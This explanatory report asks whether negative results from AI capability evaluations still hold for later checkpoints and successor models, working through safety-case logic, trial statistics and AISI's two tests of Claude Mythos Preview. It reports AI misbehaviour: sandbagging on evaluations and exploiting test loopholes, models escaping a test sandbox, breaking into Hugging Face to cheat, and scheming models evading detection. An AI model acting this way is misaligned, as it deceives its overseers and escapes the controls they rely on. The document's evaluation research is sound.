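# Whether capability evaluation results carry over to later AI checkpoints and successor models

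## What a negative test result shows, and what must hold for it to carry over

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release to look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network unaided or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these tests from "alignment evaluations", which measure whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. Developers have relied heavily on showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a model that cannot do a harmful thing is safe in that respect whatever its tendencies.

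A negative result comes from testing one version of a model. The developer then continues training the model, updates it after release, and replaces it with a new one some months later. Repeating every test after every change is impractical. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large AI companies, says the more demanding tests take a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a level of concern, and longer if the results are unexpected. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also acknowledges that developers cannot run evaluations constantly. The practical question is therefore whether a negative result still holds after further training.

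### What changes after a test

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the network processes an enormous body of text and other data while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Post-training then refines the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a chosen dataset, such as worked solutions to programming problems. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training process rewards the good ones, as judged by human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether the code runs. Developers usually alternate between post-training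 and testing until they are satisfied, and they often continue fine-tuning after release.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. A successor model is a later model from the same developer as the evaluated one, with further or different training. Some successors continue training from an old checkpoint. Others are trained from scratch with a new design and new data, so their weights share no history with the tested model's, and the two models have only similar methods in common.

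One common measure of the distance between models is effective compute, which is the computation spent on training, adjusted for gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a better method reaches the same performance with half the computation, the same amount of computation now counts as twice the effective compute. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that some companies use the term loosely, for anything that makes models more capable. The adjustment matters more than it used to because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. Two checkpoints a few weeks apart in post-training may have used nearly the same amount of raw computation and still differ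 in skill.

Performance can also change without any change to the weights. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so that it can run a program, read the error and try again. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuning, which produces a different agent, from a new scaffold, which changes the system around the same agent. Scaffolds are one part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computation at run time. A result therefore depends on the evaluators' effort as well as on the model, and either may change after the test.

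### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause unacceptable harm in a given setting. It is a standard tool in safety engineering, and the British nuclear industry adopted it in 1965. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted it to advanced AI and described four kinds of argument. The simplest is inability, the argument that the system is not capable of causing such harm. They compare it to explaining that a robber will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant, a reason that does not depend on locks or guards.

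For an AI system, the argument depends on six claims. The first is that a red team, a group that plays the attacker, has worked out how the system could cause a catastrophe if it had no restrictions. The second is that the team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real plan. The third is that the system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and the fourth is that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has. The fifth is that the system will stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment. The sixth is that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as real users, or the system itself, would be.

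The claim that a system will stay incapable depends on what happens after the test. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a system that cannot help develop a biological weapon, but continues training during use on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers the steps it was missing. They suggest that developers either keep monitoring the system's abilities or forecast them, for example from the relation between training computation and performance. Their claim also covers only a stated deployment window, and extending the window requires a new assessment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that engineers in older industries similarly maintain a safety case from the start of development until they take the system out of service.

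Clymer and colleagues also conclude that an inability argument needs a large margin of safety, because a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a task and outsiders will keep inventing better ones after the test. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could do little more than write passable paragraphs, had such a margin, since no plausible scaffold would make it dangerous. For a stronger model, the developer has to measure this margin. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task, or on its component parts, to see how close it comes to the full task. For example, a model that can only follow simple hacking instructions is far from being able to run an attack on its own.

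*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the argument in detail for cyberattacks. It starts from risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. The main example is a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and the claim to establish is that the AI system does not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Because nobody can test this on a real power grid, the proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. To set the pass mark, evaluators first need to know how non-experts and apprentices perform with only internet search. They then run the model, as an autonomous agent or as an assistant to human volunteers, and compare its results with those baselines.

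At each joint the template lists "defeaters", ways in which a claim could turn out false. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model happens to be bad at. A state attacker might own a private collection of software flaws to train on, which the evaluators lack. Against several of these, Goemans and colleagues offer the same remedy: set the capability threshold conservatively, so that a rise in performance after release does not immediately become dangerous. (A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place.)

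In some domains, developers can no longer argue that their models are unable to cause serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released models in 2025 with added safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. Clymer and colleagues had already rated the inability argument as potentially strong evidence that scales poorly to more capable systems, since a system able to automate half of cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. As models approach that point, the argument depends more on exactly how far below the threshold each model is.

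### From the tested model to the next one

Written out, the inference from an old result to a new model has five steps:

1. The developer tested the earlier model, and it failed.
2. The test drew out the model's real ability.
3. The later model is more capable by no more than some amount.
4. That amount is smaller than the safety margin.
5. So the later model lacks the capability too.

Suppose ability lies on a single scale with the threshold at *T*. The earlier model scored *s*, the test missed ability worth *e*, and later training and better tools add *g*. The negative result carries over if *s* + *e* + *g* < *T*, which means that *e* + *g* must be smaller than the safety margin, *T* − *s*. The developer knows *s* and chooses *T*, but can only estimate *e* and *g*, and underestimating either makes a model look safer than it is. Companies express their margins in various units, including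 computation and months. Calculating the margin this way requires a graded score. If the only test is a hard task that the model either passes or fails, a failure doesn't show how close the model came to passing.

An evaluation may use the wrong tasks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *Declare and Justify* that a proxy task only works if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If there is another route to the harm, a model can fail the proxy and still be dangerous. The problem is worse for a later model, which may be able to use a route that nobody thought to test because its predecessor could not use it.

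A model may have an ability that a test missed because the evaluators did not try hard enough to draw it out. Goemans and colleagues describe a thorough effort as repeated rounds of improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning on a separate set of practice tasks, until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work yields little. Testing can still miss abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that was found, only after release, to give bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, and it describes current tests as insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

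The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could do this. That judgement is now dated, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Mahran proves that behavioural tests cannot detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one, however many questions the evaluator asks. If the model draws finer distinctions than the evaluator does, it can always answer as if it did not. A safety case built only on behavioural tests must therefore assume that the model cooperated. Real sandbagging may be less exact than the proof assumes, but more tests of the same kind still cannot rule it out.

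To put an upper bound on how much better a later model is, a developer has to track everything that could have improved it. Barnett and Thiergart list architecture, data quality and training set-up alongside computation, and say the developer also needs a method for predicting abilities from those inputs. In 2024 they saw no track record for any such method. The problem should be easier within a single training run. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some companies are exploring ways to test a nearby checkpoint and then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes to the release candidate stay within acceptable limits. It calls these techniques "not yet reliable" and says developers therefore make conservative assumptions about the gap between the tested checkpoint and the release candidate.

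Another comparison, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, takes less work. If a new model consistently scores below an older one that the developer has already judged safe, on benchmarks that track the risk, the developer can apply that judgement to the new model. This works well for small and mid-range models but is less useful for a successor at the frontier, which is built to score higher.

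**The size of the margin.** Many safety plans rely on a model showing a lesser, "precursor" ability before it can do the dangerous thing, so that the developer can stop there. Barnett and Thiergart picture each evaluation as covering a stretch of further training, with the next evaluation due before that stretch ends. The plan fails if the distance from the precursor to the dangerous ability is shorter than the interval between tests. If both abilities arrive together, say because one underlying improvement produces them both, no testing schedule would give any warning. The distance to the threshold also affects how much a given improvement matters. When a model is far below the threshold, the Frontier Model Forum considers modest gains acceptable without a new in-depth assessment, because even a large measurement error would not bring the model close. When a model is near the threshold,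 a small gain on a benchmark may be a meaningful step.

Hidden ability seems harder to estimate than growth, because growth will eventually show when somebody tests the successor, while ability that nobody elicited doesn't appear in the test results. An estimate of hidden ability for one model may also be wrong for the next, which might make far better use of the same tools.

### Why "it can" lasts longer than "it cannot"

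Success on a capability test is much stronger evidence than failure. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that completes a task can do at least that much. A model that fails may still succeed with more training, a better scaffold or a new way of prompting, and there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached its limit. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) accepts this point and recommends treating results as lower bounds and adding conservative margins.

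The same asymmetry holds over time. A model whose weights don't change keeps any ability it has demonstrated. The ability usually survives further training too, because developers train models to add skills, though training on new material could in principle erode old ones. A later checkpoint that declines to perform a task may still be able to do it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safety training masks abilities that even people with few resources can recover through jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) or basic fine-tuning. If an ability has faded, relying on the old positive result only leads to unnecessary safeguards, while relying on an outdated negative result leaves a developer without safeguards it needs.

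Successes also need some scrutiny. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. A score obtained this way is poor evidence of skill at the set tasks, though the break-in itself is fairly good evidence of hacking skill.

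Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies the asymmetry between positive and negative results. If a test procedure wrongly reports a harmful ability 5% of the time, one reproduced positive finding multiplies by 20 the odds that the model has the ability. A negative result barely changes those odds if the ability appears only rarely, because a model with the ability would probably have produced a negative result too.

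### Ten failures in a row

Suppose a developer tests a model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and the model fails all ten attempts to carry out an attack from start to finish. The developer would naturally record a success rate of zero.

Let *p* be the true chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. A model that succeeds one time in ten would produce this clean record about 35% of the time, so the record hardly counts against it. To find the highest rate still compatible with the result at the usual 95% standard, set (1 − *p*)¹⁰ equal to 0.05 and solve:

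*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Zero successes in ten attempts are still consistent with a true success rate of about 26%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten more attempts with the model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula for this upper limit is familiar in medicine. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, used it for small trials in which no patient suffers a side effect, and cautioned against concluding from such trials that a treatment is harmless. The limit falls slowly with more attempts. Thirty attempts without a success lower it to 9.5% and a hundred to 3%, while Kaur gives 299 as the number needed to rule out a rate of 1%.

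All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. If the scaffold contains a broken tool, all ten attempts may fail for the same reason, and even a thousand more would show only that the model fails with that scaffold. Kaur makes the general point that the rate observed in an evaluation depends on both the model and the procedure, so the 26% limit applies only to this procedure, and the model's success rate could be higher under a better one.

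Suppose the developer's threshold is a success rate of 20%. With zero successes in ten attempts, the upper limit is already above the threshold, so the test has not shown that even the model on the range was below it, despite the gap of 20 percentage points between the observed rate and the threshold. Zero successes in thirty attempts would leave a margin of about 10 points for gains from later training and better scaffolds.

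## Two checkpoints of one model: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. Selected organisations used it to find and fix flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested two checkpoints, both named Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier checkpoint failed a test that the newer one passed.

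### The two ranges and the results

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model has to scout the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software functions. The steps fall into nine milestones, so evaluators can see how far a failed attempt got.

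The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. It has seven steps, according to the personal blog monkfrom.earth, and some sections involve ordinary IT. Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run real network because the model starts with network access, no defenders respond, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

AISI published its first results in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI cautioned against reading this as weakness at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the IT sections. The result therefore gave little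 information about its industrial skills and no way to predict how far a checkpoint that got past those sections would go.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases."

The "newer checkpoint" that AISI retested was apparently the launch version, not a later update. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early version, taken from an internal checkpoint, from a much stronger "April" version that Glasswing partners received on 7 April, and identifies the April version as the one AISI retested. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* also reports that AISI retested the version Anthropic had deployed with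 Glasswing. If so, the failure on Cooling Tower was already out of date when AISI published it, since the partners were using a model that could complete the range.

The shared name also confused the public debate. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking benchmarks, and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched the early version, which some of the benchmark results came from, but not the version Anthropic had given its partners.

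### What else changed between the tests

| | First test, reported in April | Retest, reported in May |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Earlier internal version | Version given to Glasswing partners |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | No completions, number of attempts not stated | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Token limit per attempt | 100 million | 100 million |

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so a limit on them caps how long it can work. The limit was the same in both tests, so it can't explain the improvement. AISI found that performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the limit lowered both sets of results.

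The scaffold is harder to rule out as a cause of the gain. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the agent in AISI's original experiments on The Last Ones as a standard ReAct-style agent, in which the model alternates between reasoning about its next step and acting on it. It had access to Kali Linux, a widely used collection of hacking tools. AISI does not report whether it used the same agent in the retest. It attributes the gain to the checkpoint, and nothing in its account points to another cause, but a better scaffold could have contributed.

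AISI also doesn't report how many times the earlier checkpoint attempted Cooling Tower. Epoch AI lists every model other than the April version at 0 of 10, so ten is a reasonable guess. The number of attempts affects how strongly the original failure suggests that the checkpoint lacked the capability. Ten failures in ten attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and the newer checkpoint's observed rate was 30%.

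### Was the newer checkpoint really better?

Six successes are twice as many as three, but with only ten attempts each, chance alone could easily produce the difference. Fisher's exact test measures how easily. Suppose the two checkpoints were equally able. Together they made 20 attempts at The Last Ones and succeeded nine times, and on this assumption any nine of the 20 attempts were as likely as any other nine to be the successful ones. There are 167,960 ways to pick nine attempts out of 20, and 31,060 of them leave the earlier checkpoint with three successes or fewer:

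31,060 / 167,960 ≈ 0.185

An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37. More than a third of the time, two equally able checkpoints with nine successes between them would differ by at least this much. The conventional threshold for statistical significance is a p-value below 0.05.

Cooling Tower adds a little evidence of improvement. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the probability that chance alone would give the newer one all three successes is 120/1,140, or about 0.105, and the two-sided p-value is 0.21. A one-sided test for improvement that combines both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.10, which suggests a real gain but doesn't establish one.

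AISI's figures for GPT-5.5 also changed slightly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's evaluation, while AISI's May post gives 3 of 10 and does not explain the change. With only 10 attempts, one more completion raises the success rate by ten percentage points.

A high p-value does not show that the old result was safe to reuse, because a test with ten attempts per checkpoint would miss many real differences. A developer who wants to carry over a negative result needs to know how large a gain is still consistent with the data. For The Last Ones, a standard 95% confidence interval (Newcombe's method) runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60, which few safety margins would cover.

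More attempts would reduce this uncertainty. If each checkpoint had made 30 attempts at the same success rates, giving 9 and 18 successes, the p-value would have been about 0.04. Evaluators would need nearly 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take nearly five billion tokens per checkpoint on a single range.

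Evaluators could learn more from fewer attempts by comparing the number of steps completed. Completion rates treat an attempt that stops at step 31 the same as one that stops at step 5, although it shows much more ability. AISI plots average steps against tokens spent. The step count for every attempt, with the same scaffold and limits for both checkpoints, would allow a more sensitive comparison than completion rates.

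The best evidence of a real gain comes from other tests. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and measured how far each model was ahead of the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, so the two checkpoints seem to have been about four months of ordinary progress apart. That estimate is rough, since the intervals overlap and AISI's own range is one of the benchmarks in the index, but a real difference between the checkpoints is still more likely than chance.

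Many older benchmarks would not have shown the difference between the two checkpoints. Epoch AI found that several of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, meaning the models already scored close to the maximum. AISI's suite of shorter hacking tasks had the same problem. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A developer who compared two checkpoints on tests like these could see almost no change and wrongly conclude that they were equally capable.

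The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower three times, which shows that it can do the task whether or not the difference between the checkpoints is statistically significant. Either later training added the ability, or the earlier checkpoint already had some of it and the first test missed it. In both cases, a developer relying on the original failure would have been wrong about the newer checkpoint. The positive result on The Last Ones did carry over.

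### A released model that scored below its preview

A later version can also score lower. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released a model of that name in April 2025. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI set of abstract puzzles, tested both. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the preview scored 76% on the first version of the puzzles with limited computation and 88% with the limits lifted. The released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score.

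OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that these were different models. The released model could process images, had been tuned for chat and other products, and had less computation available at run time than the preview. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but did not train the released model directly on the puzzles. Because the models differed in so many ways, nobody can say how much of the drop came from the weights.

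The gap on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, may have had little to do with checkpoints. OpenAI claimed in December that o3 scored 25% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), but when Epoch AI tested the released model in April, it scored about 10% (Dataconomy, 2025). *Behind the Numbers* (gizmotechguru, 2025) reports that Epoch AI suggested OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, more computation or a different subset of problems (180 in one version of the benchmark, 290 in the other). Glazer, who worked on FrontierMath, pointed out that the December announcement contained two scores for o3, at most 10% and at least 25%. The lower score matches Epoch AI's result, so OpenAI may have got both from the same model by testing it in different ways. The exact percentages are now only of historical interest, because in June 2026 Epoch AI released an update addressing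 errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

A company could misuse a score drop like o3's on ARC-AGI in a safety argument. The released model, at the settings customers get, might score safely below a threshold while the company keeps a stronger version that uses more computation. The lower score would describe the product fairly, but it would not show what the company's own staff could do with its models, or what a thief could do with stolen weights.

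### Which checkpoint should evaluators test?

The internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview differed materially from the one that went to partners. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that companies often ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints than the ones they shipped, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were essentially the same. That may well be true when the remaining training only adjusts a model's tone or teaches it when to refuse. A developer can check by running the same sensitive tests on both checkpoints.

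One remedy is to test the final checkpoint, which is the model people will use, but METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, objected to relying on this in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Testing just before release makes sense for cars and toys, whose main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Outsiders may steal its weights, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue aims that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers. The company may have faced these risks for months by the time evaluators see the final checkpoint. The risk of theft also remains for as long as the weights exist, even if the company stops using the model.

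METR therefore asks developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast abilities before training begins. It still wants them to test before release, which it considers necessary for preventing misuse by outside users.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case with a more recent example, the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught problems like this because they arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. An outsider with a few days' access to a finished model can't examine those procedures.

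Another reason to look at earlier checkpoints concerns a model's intentions more than its abilities. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own aims, can evade detection only if it is skilled at covert behaviour and its reasoning is hard for people to interpret. An intermediate checkpoint might not yet meet both conditions, so it might reveal something that the final one conceals.

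Early tests do not cover any of the training that follows them. AISI, a well-equipped outside body, first tested Mythos Preview before deployment and with a generous token limit, but its negative result on Cooling Tower did not hold for the version that partners received. If AISI had not tested again, the public record would have understated what the model could do.

Few evaluators could test every checkpoint thoroughly, although doing so would avoid this problem. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and rising computing costs are already putting pressure on the researchers who do this work.

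The dispute is partly about which risks a test should cover. For capabilities, it makes sense to use early and final tests for different purposes. If an early checkpoint shows a dangerous ability, the developer can strengthen its internal safeguards at once and assume that later checkpoints have the ability too. If the early checkpoint doesn't show the ability, the developer has some assurance about using that checkpoint internally, but needs to test again after substantial training and before release. A negative result from the final checkpoint is the best support for the release decision, but it comes too late to protect the company during development. When a safety argument rests on a model lacking a dangerous ability, METR and Apollo are therefore right that final testing is insufficient, but early testing can't replace it.

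AISI has proposed retesting models when specific changes occur. Evaluators would retest when a model passes the previous best on general benchmarks, whether in training or after release. They would also retest after a significant update, such as fine-tuning for a specialised field or connecting the model to new tools, and when outside developments give users new ways to draw out its abilities. The general benchmarks would need to be hard enough that scores could still rise, or they would not show the kind of gain that separated the two Mythos checkpoints.

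Apollo's preferred solution is to place evaluators inside the companies, with the same access as employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) similarly recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and study models during training, evaluation and internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and three other assessors, but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

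Apollo's pilot tests whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. It does not regularly retest what each checkpoint can do, so a jump in hacking ability between two checkpoints would fall outside its main purpose.

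## Do abilities appear suddenly? The dispute over the BIG-Bench results

AISI's two tests of Claude Mythos Preview seemed to show a sudden jump on Cooling Tower. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps occur in the models' abilities or only in their scores. If an ability grows gradually, a developer can measure how far a model is from a dangerous level and estimate how long a negative result will hold. If it appears all at once, a model that fails every attempt might be one month or many years from succeeding, with the same score either way.

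### Absent in small models, present in large ones

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They measured scale by the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and by training computation, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). On a graph of score against scale, the score for an emergent ability stays flat at about the level of random guessing and then rises well above it. Extending the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the larger models' scores.

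"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" takes many of its examples from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. One test covers arithmetic, such as adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training computation increased by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOPs. For numbers with four or five digits, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters and about 13 times as much training computation as for three digits.

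Another example, from outside BIG-Bench, is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the same general design as GPT-3 but scored above chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about eight times GPT-3's computation. An inability argument could easily go wrong in the same way, even when it rests on a real failure and a plausible reason to think that scale alone would not fix it.

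The scale at which an ability appears also isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models scored near chance, while a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better with fewer parameters and less computation. They suggest that better training data and design improvements may explain PaLM's results. A developer who knows how much computation an ability took in one family of models therefore can't assume that a successor with better data will need as much.

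### The objection: all-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Under "exact string match", a model earns a point only if every token of its answer is right. Under "multiple choice grade", it earns a point only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. A model can improve for a long time under either rule without earning a point.

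*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the idea in general form. Suppose a model's underlying skill *z* grows slowly with its scale *s*, as *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, and a benchmark reports 1 if *z* is above some pass mark and 0 otherwise. The score jumps from 0 to 1 at the pass mark, even though the skill grows gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. In the first, they had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exactly correct answers counted, performance showed the familiar jump. When the researchers scored the same outputs by "token edit distance", the number of tokens that must be changed to correct an answer, performance improved steadily with model size. They also generated many more test questions, because a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score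 zero on a 100-question test and appear to have no ability at all. On the larger test, even the smallest models got more exactly correct answers than chance would give.

Schaeffer and colleagues next examined the published BIG-Bench results. Of 39 metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergence. Exact string match and multiple choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Wei had annotated by hand. Schaeffer and colleagues then took tasks on which the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public, showed a jump under multiple choice grade. When they rescored these tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

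Finally, the researchers produced jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt changes. Among small networks that compress and rebuild pictures, larger ones were steadily more accurate. When the researchers counted only the pictures whose error fell below a cutoff, the same networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

The 92% figure is the share of claimed jumps that appeared under two metrics, and its significance depends on how many BIG-Bench results used those metrics. It does not show that 92% of the jumps would vanish under a smoother metric. Schaeffer and colleagues could check that directly only where they had the models' outputs, and PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla were private at the time.

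Wei and colleagues had also noticed part of the problem. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models gave more probability to the right answers even in the range of small models where scores stayed flat. But they could not use this to predict the scale at which scores would rise. They also pointed out that a lack of partial credit could not explain every jump, since some were on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to credit.

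Some coverage went further than the research. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI carried the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Schaeffer and colleagues had written that some reported emergent abilities seemed to be mirages, but that nothing in their paper should be taken to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully refuted the idea of emergence.

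### A chain of 32 steps

The arithmetic behind the objection is simple. If a task has *L* steps and a model succeeds at each with probability *p*, it completes the whole task with probability *p*ᴸ. For a task of 32 steps, the number in AISI's range The Last Ones, this gives:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for all 32 steps | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 71% |
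| 0.95 | 19% | 12% |
| 0.98 | 52% | Less than 0.1% |

Between the first row and the last, the model's success rate on each step rises by only eight percentage points, but its chance of finishing rises about fifteenfold. An evaluator who runs ten attempts and records only full completions will probably see none in the first case and several in the last.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the longest task a model can finish at a given success rate. For a 50% success rate, the length is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), or about 7 steps at *p* = 0.90, 14 at 0.95 and 34 at 0.98. Once a model is fairly reliable, halving its error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can complete. A benchmark of short tasks could therefore show progress slowing while the length of task the model can complete was growing quickly.

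For a safety case, the strict metric may well be the right one. If an attacker gains nothing until the last step, the chance of completing the whole chain is what matters, and it can rise steeply even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every result in BIG-Bench. Their argument is still useful because step scores can give a warning. At *p* = 0.90, ten attempts that each end at the first failure would produce nearly a hundred scored steps, enough to estimate *p* as 0.90, give or take about 0.06. At the top of that range the model would finish the task 27% of the time, so the step scores don't prove it safe, but they do show that a modest improvement would make it succeed often. A record of ten failures would not show this.

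AISI's April results show how this might work. If every step were equally hard and each attempt stopped at the first failure, Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 0.95 per step and full completion in about 22% of attempts. It never completed the range, so either the formula was too optimistic or the model was unlucky. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies completion in about 46% of attempts, but it completed the range in only 30%. The estimates are crude, but Opus 4.6's average was a fairly clear sign that a somewhat better model would complete the range.

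The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Real tasks depart from all three assumptions.

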